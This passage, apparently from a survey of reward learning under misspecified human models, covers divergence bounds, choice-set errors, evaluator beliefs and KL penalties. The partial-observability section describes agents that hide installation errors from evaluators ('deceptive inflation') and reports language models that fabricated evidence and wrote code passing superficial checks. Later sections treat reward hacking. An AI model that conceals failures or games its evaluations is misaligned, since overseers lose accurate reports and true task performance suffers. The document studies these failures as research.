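For the maximal causal entropy model, there is good reason to expect that it does. Suppose that the reward is linear in θ, that the learner knows the real transition probabilities, and that L weights later steps by the learner's discount rate. Along a whole path, the soft values of the states in between cancel on average, much as potentials do in shaping. What remains is a linear function of θ minus the soft value at the start, which is convex. L therefore never has two separate peaks, and it bends in every direction of θ that affects behaviour. (This argument is not Hong and colleagues'.)

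### False beliefs and impatience

Two corollaries connect the divergence to mistakes that people really make. The first is for people with false beliefs about what their actions will do. Many people overestimate their control over chance events, for instance. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities the person believes in and those the learner assumes, adding up the absolute differences over the possible next states. With |A| actions and rewards between −R_max and R_max, the average divergence is at most

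2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

The second is for myopic people, who discount the future more steeply than the learner assumes. If the person's discount rate is γ* and the learner assumes γ_h, the average divergence is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ_h − γ*| / ((1 − γ_h)(1 − γ*))

Both bounds shrink to zero as the model error does, which is what Hong and colleagues wanted to show, but they are very loose. With five actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount rates of 0.95 and 0.90, the second bound is 100, while the divergence itself cannot exceed about 42 because even the worst action keeps some probability under the entropy model. Near a discount rate of 0.90, the bound falls to 0.1 only if the learner's assumed rate is within about 0.0001 of the true one. The bound on the reward error is 2/c times larger.

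### Experiments with one unknown number

Hong and colleagues therefore also ran simulations in three small gridworlds. The simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and had to avoid lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The learner knew everything except the value of the goal, and tried 64 values between 1 and 4. It assumed the person was noisily optimal, but the person actually underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted too steeply. In all three gridworlds, when the divergence was small, so was the error in the inferred value. The divergence also predicted this error better than the size of the false belief did. In one gridworld, the error rose faster with the false belief than in the other two, but so did the divergence.

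The next experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown number was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines would push them sideways, and others had stopped training too early. The results were similar.

Finally, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. The learner then assumed a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal one. Both the divergence and the reward error shrank as the human policy's share of the mixture grew.

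These results are encouraging, but the experimental design ruled out the worst failures. Each learner had to infer a single number from a limited range. In the gridworlds, the goal was worth 3 and the learner could only answer between 1 and 4, so it could never be wrong by more than 2. With only one unknown number, it also could not raise one reward and lower another to compensate, which is how the reversals in the detour example arise. In the experiment with human players, increasing the human policy's share of the mixture was certain to lead to the correct model, because a mixture that consists entirely of the human policy is correct. Researchers trying to improve a model of human behaviour do not usually know which changes will make it more accurate.

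### When the model misses the bias altogether

A year earlier, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, had reached a less encouraging result with larger errors. They simulated people instead of recruiting them, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. Each simulated person used an altered version of the equation for Q*. Some planned only a few steps ahead or discounted hyperbolically. Others were too optimistic, cared only about the best moment of an experience, or felt losses more than gains.

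The main test used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The reward function had three unknown parameters with four possible values each, which makes 64 candidates. The learner observed up to 30 steps and calculated the probability of every candidate. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Treating all 64 candidates as equally likely gives a log loss of 4.16.

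When the learner knew the person's exact bias, the bias often helped. Every type of bias except exaggerated sensitivity to losses had at least one setting in which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational person. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the learner found out almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour revealed what they wanted.

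But when the learner wrongly assumed that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational, it did far worse, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the data. This assumption did much more damage than any differences between the biases. In a gridworld, for example, a short-sighted person might walk to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The learner assumes they considered both, so it concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one, and it becomes more certain of this each time the person repeats the mistake.

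The result is consistent with the bound, which allows a large reward error when a model leaves out a person's main bias, because such a model has a large divergence. When Chan and colleagues gave the learner the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it did better in many cases than with the Boltzmann-rational model. It also did better than with that model when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning only a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting too steeply.

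Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the Boltzmann-rational model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the correct reward from behaviour either. This is too strong if "correct" means having the right policy order, because a learner with the wrong β still recovers that order, even though it mispredicts people when it knows their reward.

### Why a small discount error is both harmless and fatal

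In December 2022, the same month as Hong and colleagues' analysis, Skalse and Abate reported that none of the standard models tolerates any error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities. Both analyses are right about the problems they describe, although they seem to contradict each other.

The detour example shows the most important difference. The true rewards are a = 0 for starting the detour, b = 1 for finishing it, and c = 0.8 for taking the direct route. The person's discount factor is 0.90.

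| Assumed discount rate | Inferred b if a and c are known | One possible b if all three are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.947 | 10 |
| 0.91 | 0.989 | 50 |
| 0.901 | 0.999 | 500 |

If only b is unknown, its error shrinks with the error in the discount rate, as expected from the positive theorem. But if all three rewards are unknown, b can move further from 1 as the assumed discount rate approaches the true one, and the preference still reverses.

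Strong log-concavity excludes the second case. Suppose two different values of θ led to exactly the same behaviour. The log-probability of each action is a curve that bends downwards, so it would be higher halfway between the two values than at either one. But the probabilities add up to 1, so they can't all rise. Under strong log-concavity, the feasible set therefore can't have more than one member. If potential shaping can change θ, then c is 0, 2/c is infinite, and the theorem gives no limit on the error.

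Hong and colleagues also explicitly assume that only one θ fits the data best, because they treat ambiguity as a separate question from misspecification. In the detour example, the two are connected. All the rewards in the feasible set are equally good at the assumed discount rate, so the ambiguity does harm only because that rate is wrong.

The two analyses also differ in which cases they consider. Skalse and Abate reject a model if even one pair of rewards is badly matched. The positive theorem concerns one true reward at a time, averages over the states that the person visits, and takes the expected error over possible datasets. Its bound for that reward does not depend on how poorly the model fits people with other rewards.

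The choice of distance explains the rest. In the earlier example, a person prefers one option by 0.01 and has a habit that makes the learner infer the opposite preference. The STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is 1, the maximum. But θ changes from 0.01 to −0.01, so the squared error is only 0.0004. The divergence is 0.00005, and with θ between −1 and 1, the bound on the squared error is 0.0005. Conversely, a learner that assumes half the correct β infers twice the true θ, so the squared error can be large even though the STARC distance is 0.

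Hong and colleagues mention a similar history in Bayesian statistics. In 2015 Owhadi and co-authors showed that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions. In 2020 Sprungk showed that conclusions are stable under a different measure of the distance between models.

### Objections to the positive theorem

Skalse and Abate raise three objections to Hong and colleagues' analysis. The distance between parameters can be small for opposite preferences and large for identical ones. Most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward. Strong log-concavity is an opaque condition, and Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined.

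The first objection is right about the policy order, but a small parameter distance does guarantee something. Suppose the reward for each step is linear in θ, with coefficients that form a vector of length at most B. Then the true and inferred rewards differ by at most B‖θ_h − θ*‖ on any step, and someone who follows the best policy for the inferred reward loses at most

2B ‖θ_h − θ*‖ / (1 − γ)

in absolute units, whatever the transition probabilities are. This is enough for a user who knows what a point is worth. It is no use to one who knows only that the person preferred one option slightly.

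The objection about uniqueness is the most serious. However, engineers rarely allow every possible reward function. They choose a few features, such as travel time and number of changes, and infer a weight for each, which may leave no room for potential shaping. This restriction may avoid Skalse and Abate's negative results, but only if the true reward has this form, so it replaces one assumption about the person with another. If the commuter also cares about getting wet and the model has no term for rain, the learner has to attribute the effect of rain on their choices to something else.

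Hong and colleagues offer an intuition, a counterexample and experiments on log-concavity, but no general account of when the condition holds. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it. The argument about the average L gives a partial answer for the entropy model with linear rewards. It does not help if the learner plans with the wrong transition probabilities, because the soft values then no longer cancel.

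### Later work on imperfect demonstrators

Hong and colleagues' half-trained pilots had stopped learning before the reward learner observed them, so their policies were fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on imperfect demonstrators generally assumed a fixed policy, and studies how to infer rewards from a demonstrator who is still improving.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes only a limit on how much return each demonstrator loses, rather than an exact observation model. It keeps every reward function under which all demonstrators stay within their limits. It can exclude a wrong reward only if some demonstrator is already close to the limit. If moving towards the wrong reward raises the optimal policy's return by more than it raises this demonstrator's, the demonstrator's loss exceeds the limit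 and the method excludes that reward. If a demonstrator loses more return than the declared limit allows, the method may discard the true reward.

Other guarantees allow for one kind of error but assume the rest of the model is correct. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that can't see the full state and has an approximate model of the environment. It bounds how far the learner's mistaken beliefs about the state can distort the features from which it infers the reward, but assumes that people compare trips exactly as the noisy comparison formula predicts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives separate bounds for errors in estimating the policy and the values, but these bounds hold only for people who follow the entropy model.

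*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends its guarantees to experts who do not quite follow the assumed model. The learner chooses the environments in which it observes an expert, and must infer a reward that also works in the others. Rewards are linear in θ, and the learner assumes the entropy model. It estimates θ only in the directions that affect behaviour in at least one available environment, so it does not need a unique best-fitting reward.

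The theorem requires the expert to act exactly as the model predicts for some reward close to the true one. Skalse and Abate's exact condition for ε-robustness has the same form, with the transformation t supplying the nearby reward. Here, though, the same nearby reward has to explain the expert in every available environment. After enough demonstrations, the loss in each of these environments is at most, up to constant factors,

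sampling error + ε_mis

where ε_mis is the most that the expert loses in any of the environments by not acting optimally for the true reward. The sampling error falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations, but no number of demonstrations removes ε_mis.

If the expert is simply more or less random than the learner assumes, ε_mis grows at most quadratically. Let η = 1/α be the decisiveness that the learner assumes and η_E the expert's real decisiveness. Then

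ε_mis ≤ (η_E/η − 1)² × K

where K depends on how sensitive the expert's behaviour is to the size of the rewards. For one choice between two options that differ by 1 point, with η = 1, K is about 0.2. An expert who is 10 per cent more decisive than assumed then loses at most 0.002 points, and one who is 20 per cent more decisive at most 0.008. The policy order would survive this error at no cost at all. There is a loss here because the guarantee also counts the bonus for randomness, and an expert who is too decisive gets less of it.

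However, the nearby reward must be within 1/(ηBH(H + 1)) of the true θ in the directions that affect behaviour. Here H is the number of steps in the task, and B again limits the length of the coefficients for each step. For the single choice, this allows the expert's decisiveness to be off by 50 per cent. In a ten-step task with η = 1, B = 1 and a θ of length 1 in those directions, it allows an error of less than 1 per cent.

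## Wrong assumptions about the person's options and information

A choice is evidence of what someone wants only when compared with their alternatives. A learner therefore needs information about which options the person had and what they knew about them. In a 2017 essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans pointed out that mistakes about either can lead to strange conclusions. For example, if a learner's model wrongly includes an action among the person's options, the learner may infer that the person strongly dislikes that action.

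### Options the person never had

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a plain packet that costs less and holds more peanuts, but the shopper doesn't notice it. A learner that assumes the shopper compared the two packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and doesn't mind paying more for fewer peanuts.

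This learner may be right that people are Boltzmann-rational, and even know β. Its only mistake is about the *choice set* C, the options from which the person chose. After seeing a choice c, it updates its belief in each candidate reward θ by

P(θ | c, C) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β r_θ(c')), with the sum over all c' in C

where r_θ(c) is the value of c under θ. A wrong choice set changes only the sum, but that can be enough to reverse the conclusion.

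Suppose a shop sells the same peanuts at £2, £3 and £4. A thrifty shopper loses a point for every pound spent, while a showy one gains a point. The learner gives the two types equal prior probability and assumes β = 1. The real shopper is thrifty, but notices only the £3 and £4 packets and buys the £3 one.

| Options the learner assumes | Probability it gives to "thrifty" |
|---|---|
| £3 and £4 (correct) | 73% |
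| £2, £3 and £4 | 50% |
| £2 and £3 | 27% |

In the last row, the learner's model includes the cheap packet that the shopper missed, but not the expensive one that they rejected. The shopper therefore seems to have picked the most expensive packet available. If the shopper makes the same choice five times, the learner's probability that they are thrifty falls below 1 per cent. Anyone who used the inferred reward to shop for them would buy the £4 packet, which has a normalised regret of 1.

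### Which mismatches do harm

Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors into five classes, each labelled with a letter and a number. To assign the letter, they took the best option among the person's real options and those the learner assumes. A means that the person could choose it, and B means that only the learner thinks they could. The number 1 means that the learner leaves out some real options, 2 that it adds some unreal ones, and 3 that it does both. B1 is impossible, because a learner that adds no options cannot add the best one. The classes exclude cases in which the person chooses something the learner believes to be impossible. The learner can detect those cases, and should then fall back on some safe policy.

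They tested each class in four simulated grids of 20 × 20 squares, with six random pairs of choice sets per grid. An agent had up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the far corner, and some squares contained lava. The learner knew the value of the goal, but not how much the person minded lava or each extra step. The simulated person demonstrated the best route in their real choice set. The learner then inferred a reward twice, once assuming the real choice set and once assuming the wrong one, and planned a route for each reward.

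Regret here is the true return of the first route minus that of the second, in absolute units. It can be negative because the learner in the first route has the right choice set but has seen only one demonstration.

| Class | Assumed options | Person could choose the best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Some added | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
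| B2 | Some added | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some missing, some added | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so the wrong choice set usually made no difference to the outcome. The high mean for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret. The worst of its 24 cases had a regret of 24.7, which is half the total for the class.

These disasters can happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set, as in the last row of the peanuts table. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the person had only two bad routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The learner's assumed set left out the other bad route but included several shorter and safer ones, so it inferred that the person liked both lava and long journeys. In class B2, the option that the person rejected stays in the assumed set, so the learner can still infer that they avoided something worse.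 This protection fails if the person had only one option, like the shopper who noticed only the flashy packet.

The errors in A2 were slightly helpful on average. Suppose a thrifty shopper notices only the £2 and £3 packets and buys the one for £2. A learner with the right choice set gives a 73 per cent probability that the shopper is thrifty. A learner that also includes the £4 packet gives 88 per cent, because it counts that packet as rejected even though the shopper never saw it. In Freedman and colleagues' measurements, A2 tended to make the learner *less* confident than it should be. In the peanut example it makes the learner more confident, so this effect probably depends on the task.

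Swapping the real and assumed sets turns A1 into A2, and vice versa, and changes the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues therefore proved that the expected regret is zero if both directions are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set. But a designer's mistakes may well be mostly in one direction, since someone who lists everything in the shop will usually assume too many options.

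Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. In the peanuts table, adding the £4 packet turns a wrong conclusion into no conclusion. This does not always work, however. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they took "goal" to mean "end". The learner's set included one more route, which avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and this addition led to a regret of 0.67.

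### What the person believed

People can also have all the options the learner assumes but be wrong about where those options lead. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer they wanted a walk, not a drink. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different reward.

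These are large, specific versions of the errors in transition probabilities discussed earlier. A person can also have information that the learner lacks. If a commuter walks because they have heard that the bridge is closed, a learner without that information may infer that they dislike buses.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and keeps putting it off until the last one. After six days, a model that treated Alice as optimal apart from random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she did it, the estimate jumped back to roughly its starting value, because the model now attributed her whole sequence of choices to noise. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

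### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare an AI system's attempts at a task, a learner infers a reward from the comparisons, and the system trains on that reward. ChatGPT and many other language models were trained this way. The standard version assumes that evaluators see everything that happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues studied what the learner infers when evaluators don't see everything (*When Your AIs Deceive You*, 2024).

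In their model, an evaluator sees some observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and makes Boltzmann-rational comparisons of the expected returns under that belief. A learner that ignores this gap infers how good each attempt *looks*. With unlimited comparisons, and if the same events always produce the same observations, the system then maximises

J_obs(π) = the average return that the evaluator would expect after seeing what π lets them see

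in place of the true return J(π).

In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only a log. When the agent installs CUDA, it can leave error messages visible or add a command that suppresses them. If it suppresses them, a failed installation produces the same log as never trying to install CUDA. Suppose the evaluator thinks these two explanations are equally likely, and that hiding a failure lowers the reward by 4 points on top of the penalty for the failure itself.

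| What happens after the driver is installed | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows it | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides it | −8 | −3.5 |
| The agent stops without trying | 1 | −3.5 |

The apparent return of −3.5 is the average of −8 and 1. A hidden failure therefore looks slightly better than an open one, though it is really much worse. If CUDA installs half the time, the two policies compare as follows:

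- Installing openly has a true return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and looks just as good as it is.
- Hiding any error has a true return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1.5, but an apparent return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−3.5) = 3.75.

An agent that optimises the inferred reward hides its errors and has a return of 1.5, while the best possible return is 3.5, so the regret is 2. The worst policy is to try installing CUDA without the driver, which always fails, and hide the failure, for a return of −9. The gap between the best and worst returns is therefore 12.5, and the normalised regret is 2 / 12.5 = 0.16. The worst-case regret is much higher. An agent that does nothing has a return of 0 and leaves the same empty log as the worst policy. If the evaluator is again evenly split between the two explanations, switching from doing nothing to the worst policy looks harmless but loses 9 / 12.5 = 0.72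 of the gap.

Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for this behaviour, in which the agent gets a better evaluation by making the evaluator overestimate the return more. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the agent sacrifices true return so that the evaluator underestimates it less. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole hour with their supervisor going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

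An agent can also overjustify in the CUDA example. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should install the driver and stop. If the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure, stopping has an apparent return of −7.1, although its true return is 1. Trying the installation openly has a true and apparent return of −2.5. The agent therefore tries an installation that will probably fail, only to show the evaluator that it isn't concealing a failure, and its regret is 3.5.

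At least one of the two problems must occur whenever partial observation leads the agent from a truly optimal policy to a worse one that looks better. The reason is that, for any policy,

J_obs − J = average overestimate − average underestimate

The move raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side grows. Either the overestimate must then rise or the underestimate must fall.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes evidence of something similar in real language models. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback raised the performance that evaluators perceived by 9.4 points, while the true score fell by 1.8. The model had learned to fabricate evidence, argue consistently but fallaciously, and write unreadable code that passed superficial checks.

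### When the learner knows what the evaluator missed

A learner could instead model the evaluator's beliefs. When Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings, the learner found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The standard method did not find the best policy in any of the four.

Evaluators cannot express a preference between outcomes they can't tell apart. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the comparisons determine only the average value of these two outcomes. A reward that is enormous for success with errors suppressed, and correspondingly low for success without, fits the feedback perfectly, yet an agent trained on it still learns to suppress errors. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this one affects which policy is best.

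Lang and colleagues proved that, if no such ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. Like Hong and colleagues' positive theorem, this guarantee requires a single possible answer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that the learner need not know the evaluator's exact beliefs, because a more general model works just as well if it covers the true one and leaves no ambiguity.

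### People who are still finding out what they like

Some people lack information about their own tastes. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. A learner that assumes those early choices were informed will misinterpret them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies two models of such a person.

The first is a *no-regret* learner, who may choose in any way at all as long as their average loss goes to zero. If a_t is their choice at time t, this means

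max_a Σₜ R*(a) − Σₜ R*(a_t) ≤ f(T), where f(T) / T shrinks to zero as the number of choices T grows

The second is a Boltzmann-rational person whose choices follow their current estimate of the reward, which gets closer to the truth over time.

For the first model, the paper proves a guarantee only about the best option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who watches the choices can name a reward function at each step so that acting on these functions loses less than 1 + f(T) of true reward in total. The observer does this by giving a reward of 1 to the person's last choice and 0 to everything else. Acting on this reward means copying the person one step late, so it loses no more than they did, apart from the first step. The guarantee therefore holds even though the observer has learned hardly anything, and an assistant that used this reward would never do much better than the person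 it was copying.

No method can guarantee more than this for a no-regret learner. Someone who watches only thrillers from the start may like nothing else, or may like every genre equally. They make the same choices and have no regret in either case, so any estimate of the whole reward function must stay wrong in at least one of them.

The second model does allow an estimate of the whole reward function, because the person keeps choosing worse options at a rate that depends on how much worse they are. The observer again uses the logarithmic reward, taking each option's share of all choices so far as its probability, and shifts the results so they add up to a fixed total. If the person's errors add up to no more than about √T, the observer's average error also shrinks to zero, at a rate of roughly √(log T / T). The bound worsens in proportion to the rarity of the rarest option. The observer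 also has to know β.

Because the observer averages over all the viewer's choices, early mistakes also take a long time to fade. Suppose thrillers are really better than comedies by 1 point and β = 1, but the viewer chose thrillers only 30 times in their first 100 films. From then on they choose thrillers 73 per cent of the time. The observer needs another 87 films to see that they prefer thrillers, and about 2,000 to estimate the preference to within 0.1.

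### Direction and size

In all these cases, the harm depends on what the error leads the learner to infer, and the size of the error can be a poor guide to the harm. Suppose one option is better than another by 1 point, and the learner uses a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, which predicts that people will choose the better option 73 per cent of the time. One person's habit lowers this to 49 per cent, and another's raises it to 93 per cent. The KL divergence from the model is 0.13 for both people. From the first person, the learner infers that the worse option is slightly better, so the normalised regret is 1. From the second, it infers that the better option is better by 2.6 points, so the regret is 0. The squared error in the inferred difference is larger for the second person, at 2.5 against 1.1.

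A bound based on the divergence has to cover both people, so it can't distinguish the harmful error from the harmless one. But researchers sometimes know which direction of error is safer. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) inferred rewards from only a few pieces of feedback and found that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. With unlimited data, a wrong β would not affect the policy order, but with little data it determines how much a single mistake affects the inferred reward. If someone picks an option that is worse by 1 point, a learner that assumes β = 5 assigns the opposite preference 148 times the likelihood of the true one. At β = 0.2, the factor is only 1.2. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend using a lower estimate of β when in doubt.

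Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, found a similar asymmetry for people who may or may not be trying to teach. Suppose a robot must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who is just going somewhere takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that expects a teacher and sees someone on the pavement therefore becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, though it may be wrong. A robot that does not expect teaching only raises its probability that the grass is forbidden from a half to two thirds.

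Milli and Dragan proved that mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is never better than mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person. In their proof, a robot that expects no teaching does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, since teaching is meant to help it. That robot is also the best possible match for an ordinary person, so a robot that expects teaching can't do better with that person. In data from 60 people, the robot that expected no teaching did slightly better even with those who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

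A larger error does not always do more damage than a smaller one in the same direction. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies evaluators who misjudge how competent an agent will be after training. An evaluator who expects perfect driving may prefer a short road along a cliff, which is dangerous for a car that sometimes swerves. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper bounds the loss by δ / (1 − γ), where δ is the largest error in the evaluator's estimate of an action's long-run value and γ is the discount factor.

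In their simulated grid, though, the loss did not rise steadily with the error. When the agent made no random moves, its average return was 7.9 with evaluators who expected no random moves, 3.5 with those who expected 10 per cent, 1.7 at 30 per cent and 3.5 again at 50 per cent. When it made 10 per cent random moves, evaluators who wrongly expected none produced a better agent than those who correctly expected 10 per cent (3.1 against 1.5). Real evaluators can make this kind of error. In a study with 46 people per group, people who first saw a simulated car crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who first saw it drive well.

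Predictive accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of their actions. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong may predict fewer, even though it is much closer to the truth about what the person wants.

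Milli and Dragan give an example of a model that predicts behaviour better but infers goals worse. Three people have one goal and six have another, and three of the nine behave ambiguously, in a way that fits either goal. The first model correctly treats ambiguous behaviour as equally common under both goals. The second wrongly treats it as twice as common under the second goal, and so gives the nine people's behaviour, given their goals, a quarter of the probability that the first model does. But both models also wrongly assume that the two goals are equally common. In the second model the two errors cancel, so it gives a higher probability to the nine people's true goals. If both models started with the correct proportions, the first would be better at inferring goals too.

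## Testing an inferred reward

The most direct way to test a reward-learning method is to simulate a person. Researchers choose the true reward, generate behaviour from it and run the learner on that behaviour. They then compare the inferred reward with the true one, and the result depends on how they make the comparison.

Suppose the true rewards are again (3, 2, 0). A person with β = 2 chooses the three options 87.9, 11.9 and 0.2 per cent of the time, and a test set contains them in the same proportions. The table compares candidates A, B and C from earlier with a new one, D.

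| Candidate | Mean squared error on the test set | Random pairs from the test set in the wrong order | Normalised regret after full optimisation | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (2, 3, 0) | 1.00 | 21% | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| B: (3, 0, 2) | 0.48 | 0.05% | 0 | 0.65 |
| C: (7, 5, 1) | 15.1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| D: (3, 2, 3.1) | 0.02 | 0.4% | 1 | 0.80 |

Error on held-out data is the easiest measure to obtain, since it requires true rewards only for the examples in the test set. Here, D has the smallest error even though optimising it selects the worst option, and C has the largest even though it ranks every policy correctly. Counting wrongly ordered pairs solves the problem with C because the count ignores scale, which is one reason Sriraman and Block (2026) prefer it in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. However, the count still puts D far ahead of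 A.

Researchers can also optimise the inferred reward and score the resulting policy with the true one. This test catches D, but it takes a lot of computation, and Skalse and colleagues point out that a bad score may result from the training algorithm rather than the reward. A good score applies only to one policy in one environment. For example, B gets a perfect score, but an agent that follows B would choose the worst option if the best one became unavailable.

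A reward distance flags both B and D without any training. But the warning about B is a false alarm for someone who will always have the first option. In large environments, sampling error can also make the distance look much bigger than it is.

### Low error with high regret

D is off by 3.1 points on the third option, but the mean squared error is only 0.02 because that option is so rare in the test set. The third option is the only one that matters once someone optimises D.

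A slightly smaller error would have ruled this out, because any reward with a mean squared error below about 0.0195 on this test set ranks the first option highest. But if the person chose the third option a thousand times less often, that threshold would be about a thousand times lower.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that, for decision problems in general, a low enough error on the test distribution guarantees low regret. But it also proves that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward can reach that level and still lead to high regret. This can happen whenever the steps of some bad policy are rare enough in the data, which is hard to avoid in large environments. If 1,000 bad policies have no steps in common, the steps of at least one make up no more than a thousandth of the data, however researchers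 collect it.

The problem can also arise without rare steps. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every action is common. In terms of the commute, suppose people rate their trips from 0 to 1, and half of all mornings are sunny. Sunshine adds 0.75 to any rating, and the bus always scores 0.125 more than walking. People take the bus on three in four rainy mornings but only one in four sunny ones. The average rating is 0.31 for the bus and 0.56 for walking. A learner that ignores the weather infers these averages and recommends walking, which is the worst policy. Its mean squared error on new ratings is 0.11. Rewards of 0.125 for the bus and 0 for walking would correctly favor the bus, but their error is higher, at 0.28.

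Comparing only trips made in the same weather removes the effect of sunshine, and the right rewards then fit perfectly. But Lee and colleagues found that such comparisons are not always better than absolute ratings. If people nearly always do the same thing in the same weather, there are few useful pairs, and absolute ratings may give more information.

When the observation model is wrong, an inferred reward can have the lowest possible error and still lead to bad behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a small problem with three states, which can be thought of as looking for a restaurant, queueing and eating. Suppose the states have rewards of 0, −1 and 2 per step, and looking succeeds one time in ten. The best policy then averages 0.083 per step. People who compare the states take into account what each one leads to, so they prefer queueing to looking. The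 learner assumes they are comparing immediate rewards, so it infers that the reward for queueing is 0.83 higher than the reward for looking. An agent that optimises this inferred reward stays in the queue forever and averages a true reward of −1 per step. More comparisons of the same kind would only confirm the inferred reward.

### Penalties for unusual behaviour

When developers train language models on inferred rewards, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The most common penalty is λ times the KL divergence, and the best policy then takes each option in proportion to

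π_ref(a) × exp(R_h(a) / λ)

This makes D almost harmless. If the reference policy is the person's own behaviour and λ = 0.5, the new policy takes the third option only 0.3 per cent of the time.

The protection fails if the option is rarer and the error in its inferred reward is larger. Suppose the reference policy takes the first option 88 per cent of the time, the second 12 per cent, and the third once in a million. A learner infers rewards of 3, 2 and 12.2 for these options. The mean squared error is 0.00015, far smaller than D's, but with λ = 0.5 the new policy takes the third option, which is the worst, 99 per cent of the time. Fluri and co-authors showed that, in general, regularised training can also lead to high regret when the error is low.

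How much a KL penalty helps depends on how large the rare errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the inferred reward as the true reward plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls off slowly, some policies score extremely well on the inferred reward but no better than the reference policy on the true one. If the error has a light tail and is independent of the true reward, optimising with the penalty raises the true reward.

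A χ² (chi-squared) penalty is stricter because it squares the ratio between the new and old probabilities. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that it can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. In a problem with one state, the guarantee takes the form

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [ inferred gain / σ_h − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

where r is the correlation between the true and inferred rewards under the reference policy, and σ and σ_h are their standard deviations there. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the corresponding penalty strength as σ_h √(1 − r²). In the one-in-a-million example, r is 0.9993. Switching to the third option raises the inferred reward by 9.2 points, but the penalty is about 12 points, so the switch no longer pays.

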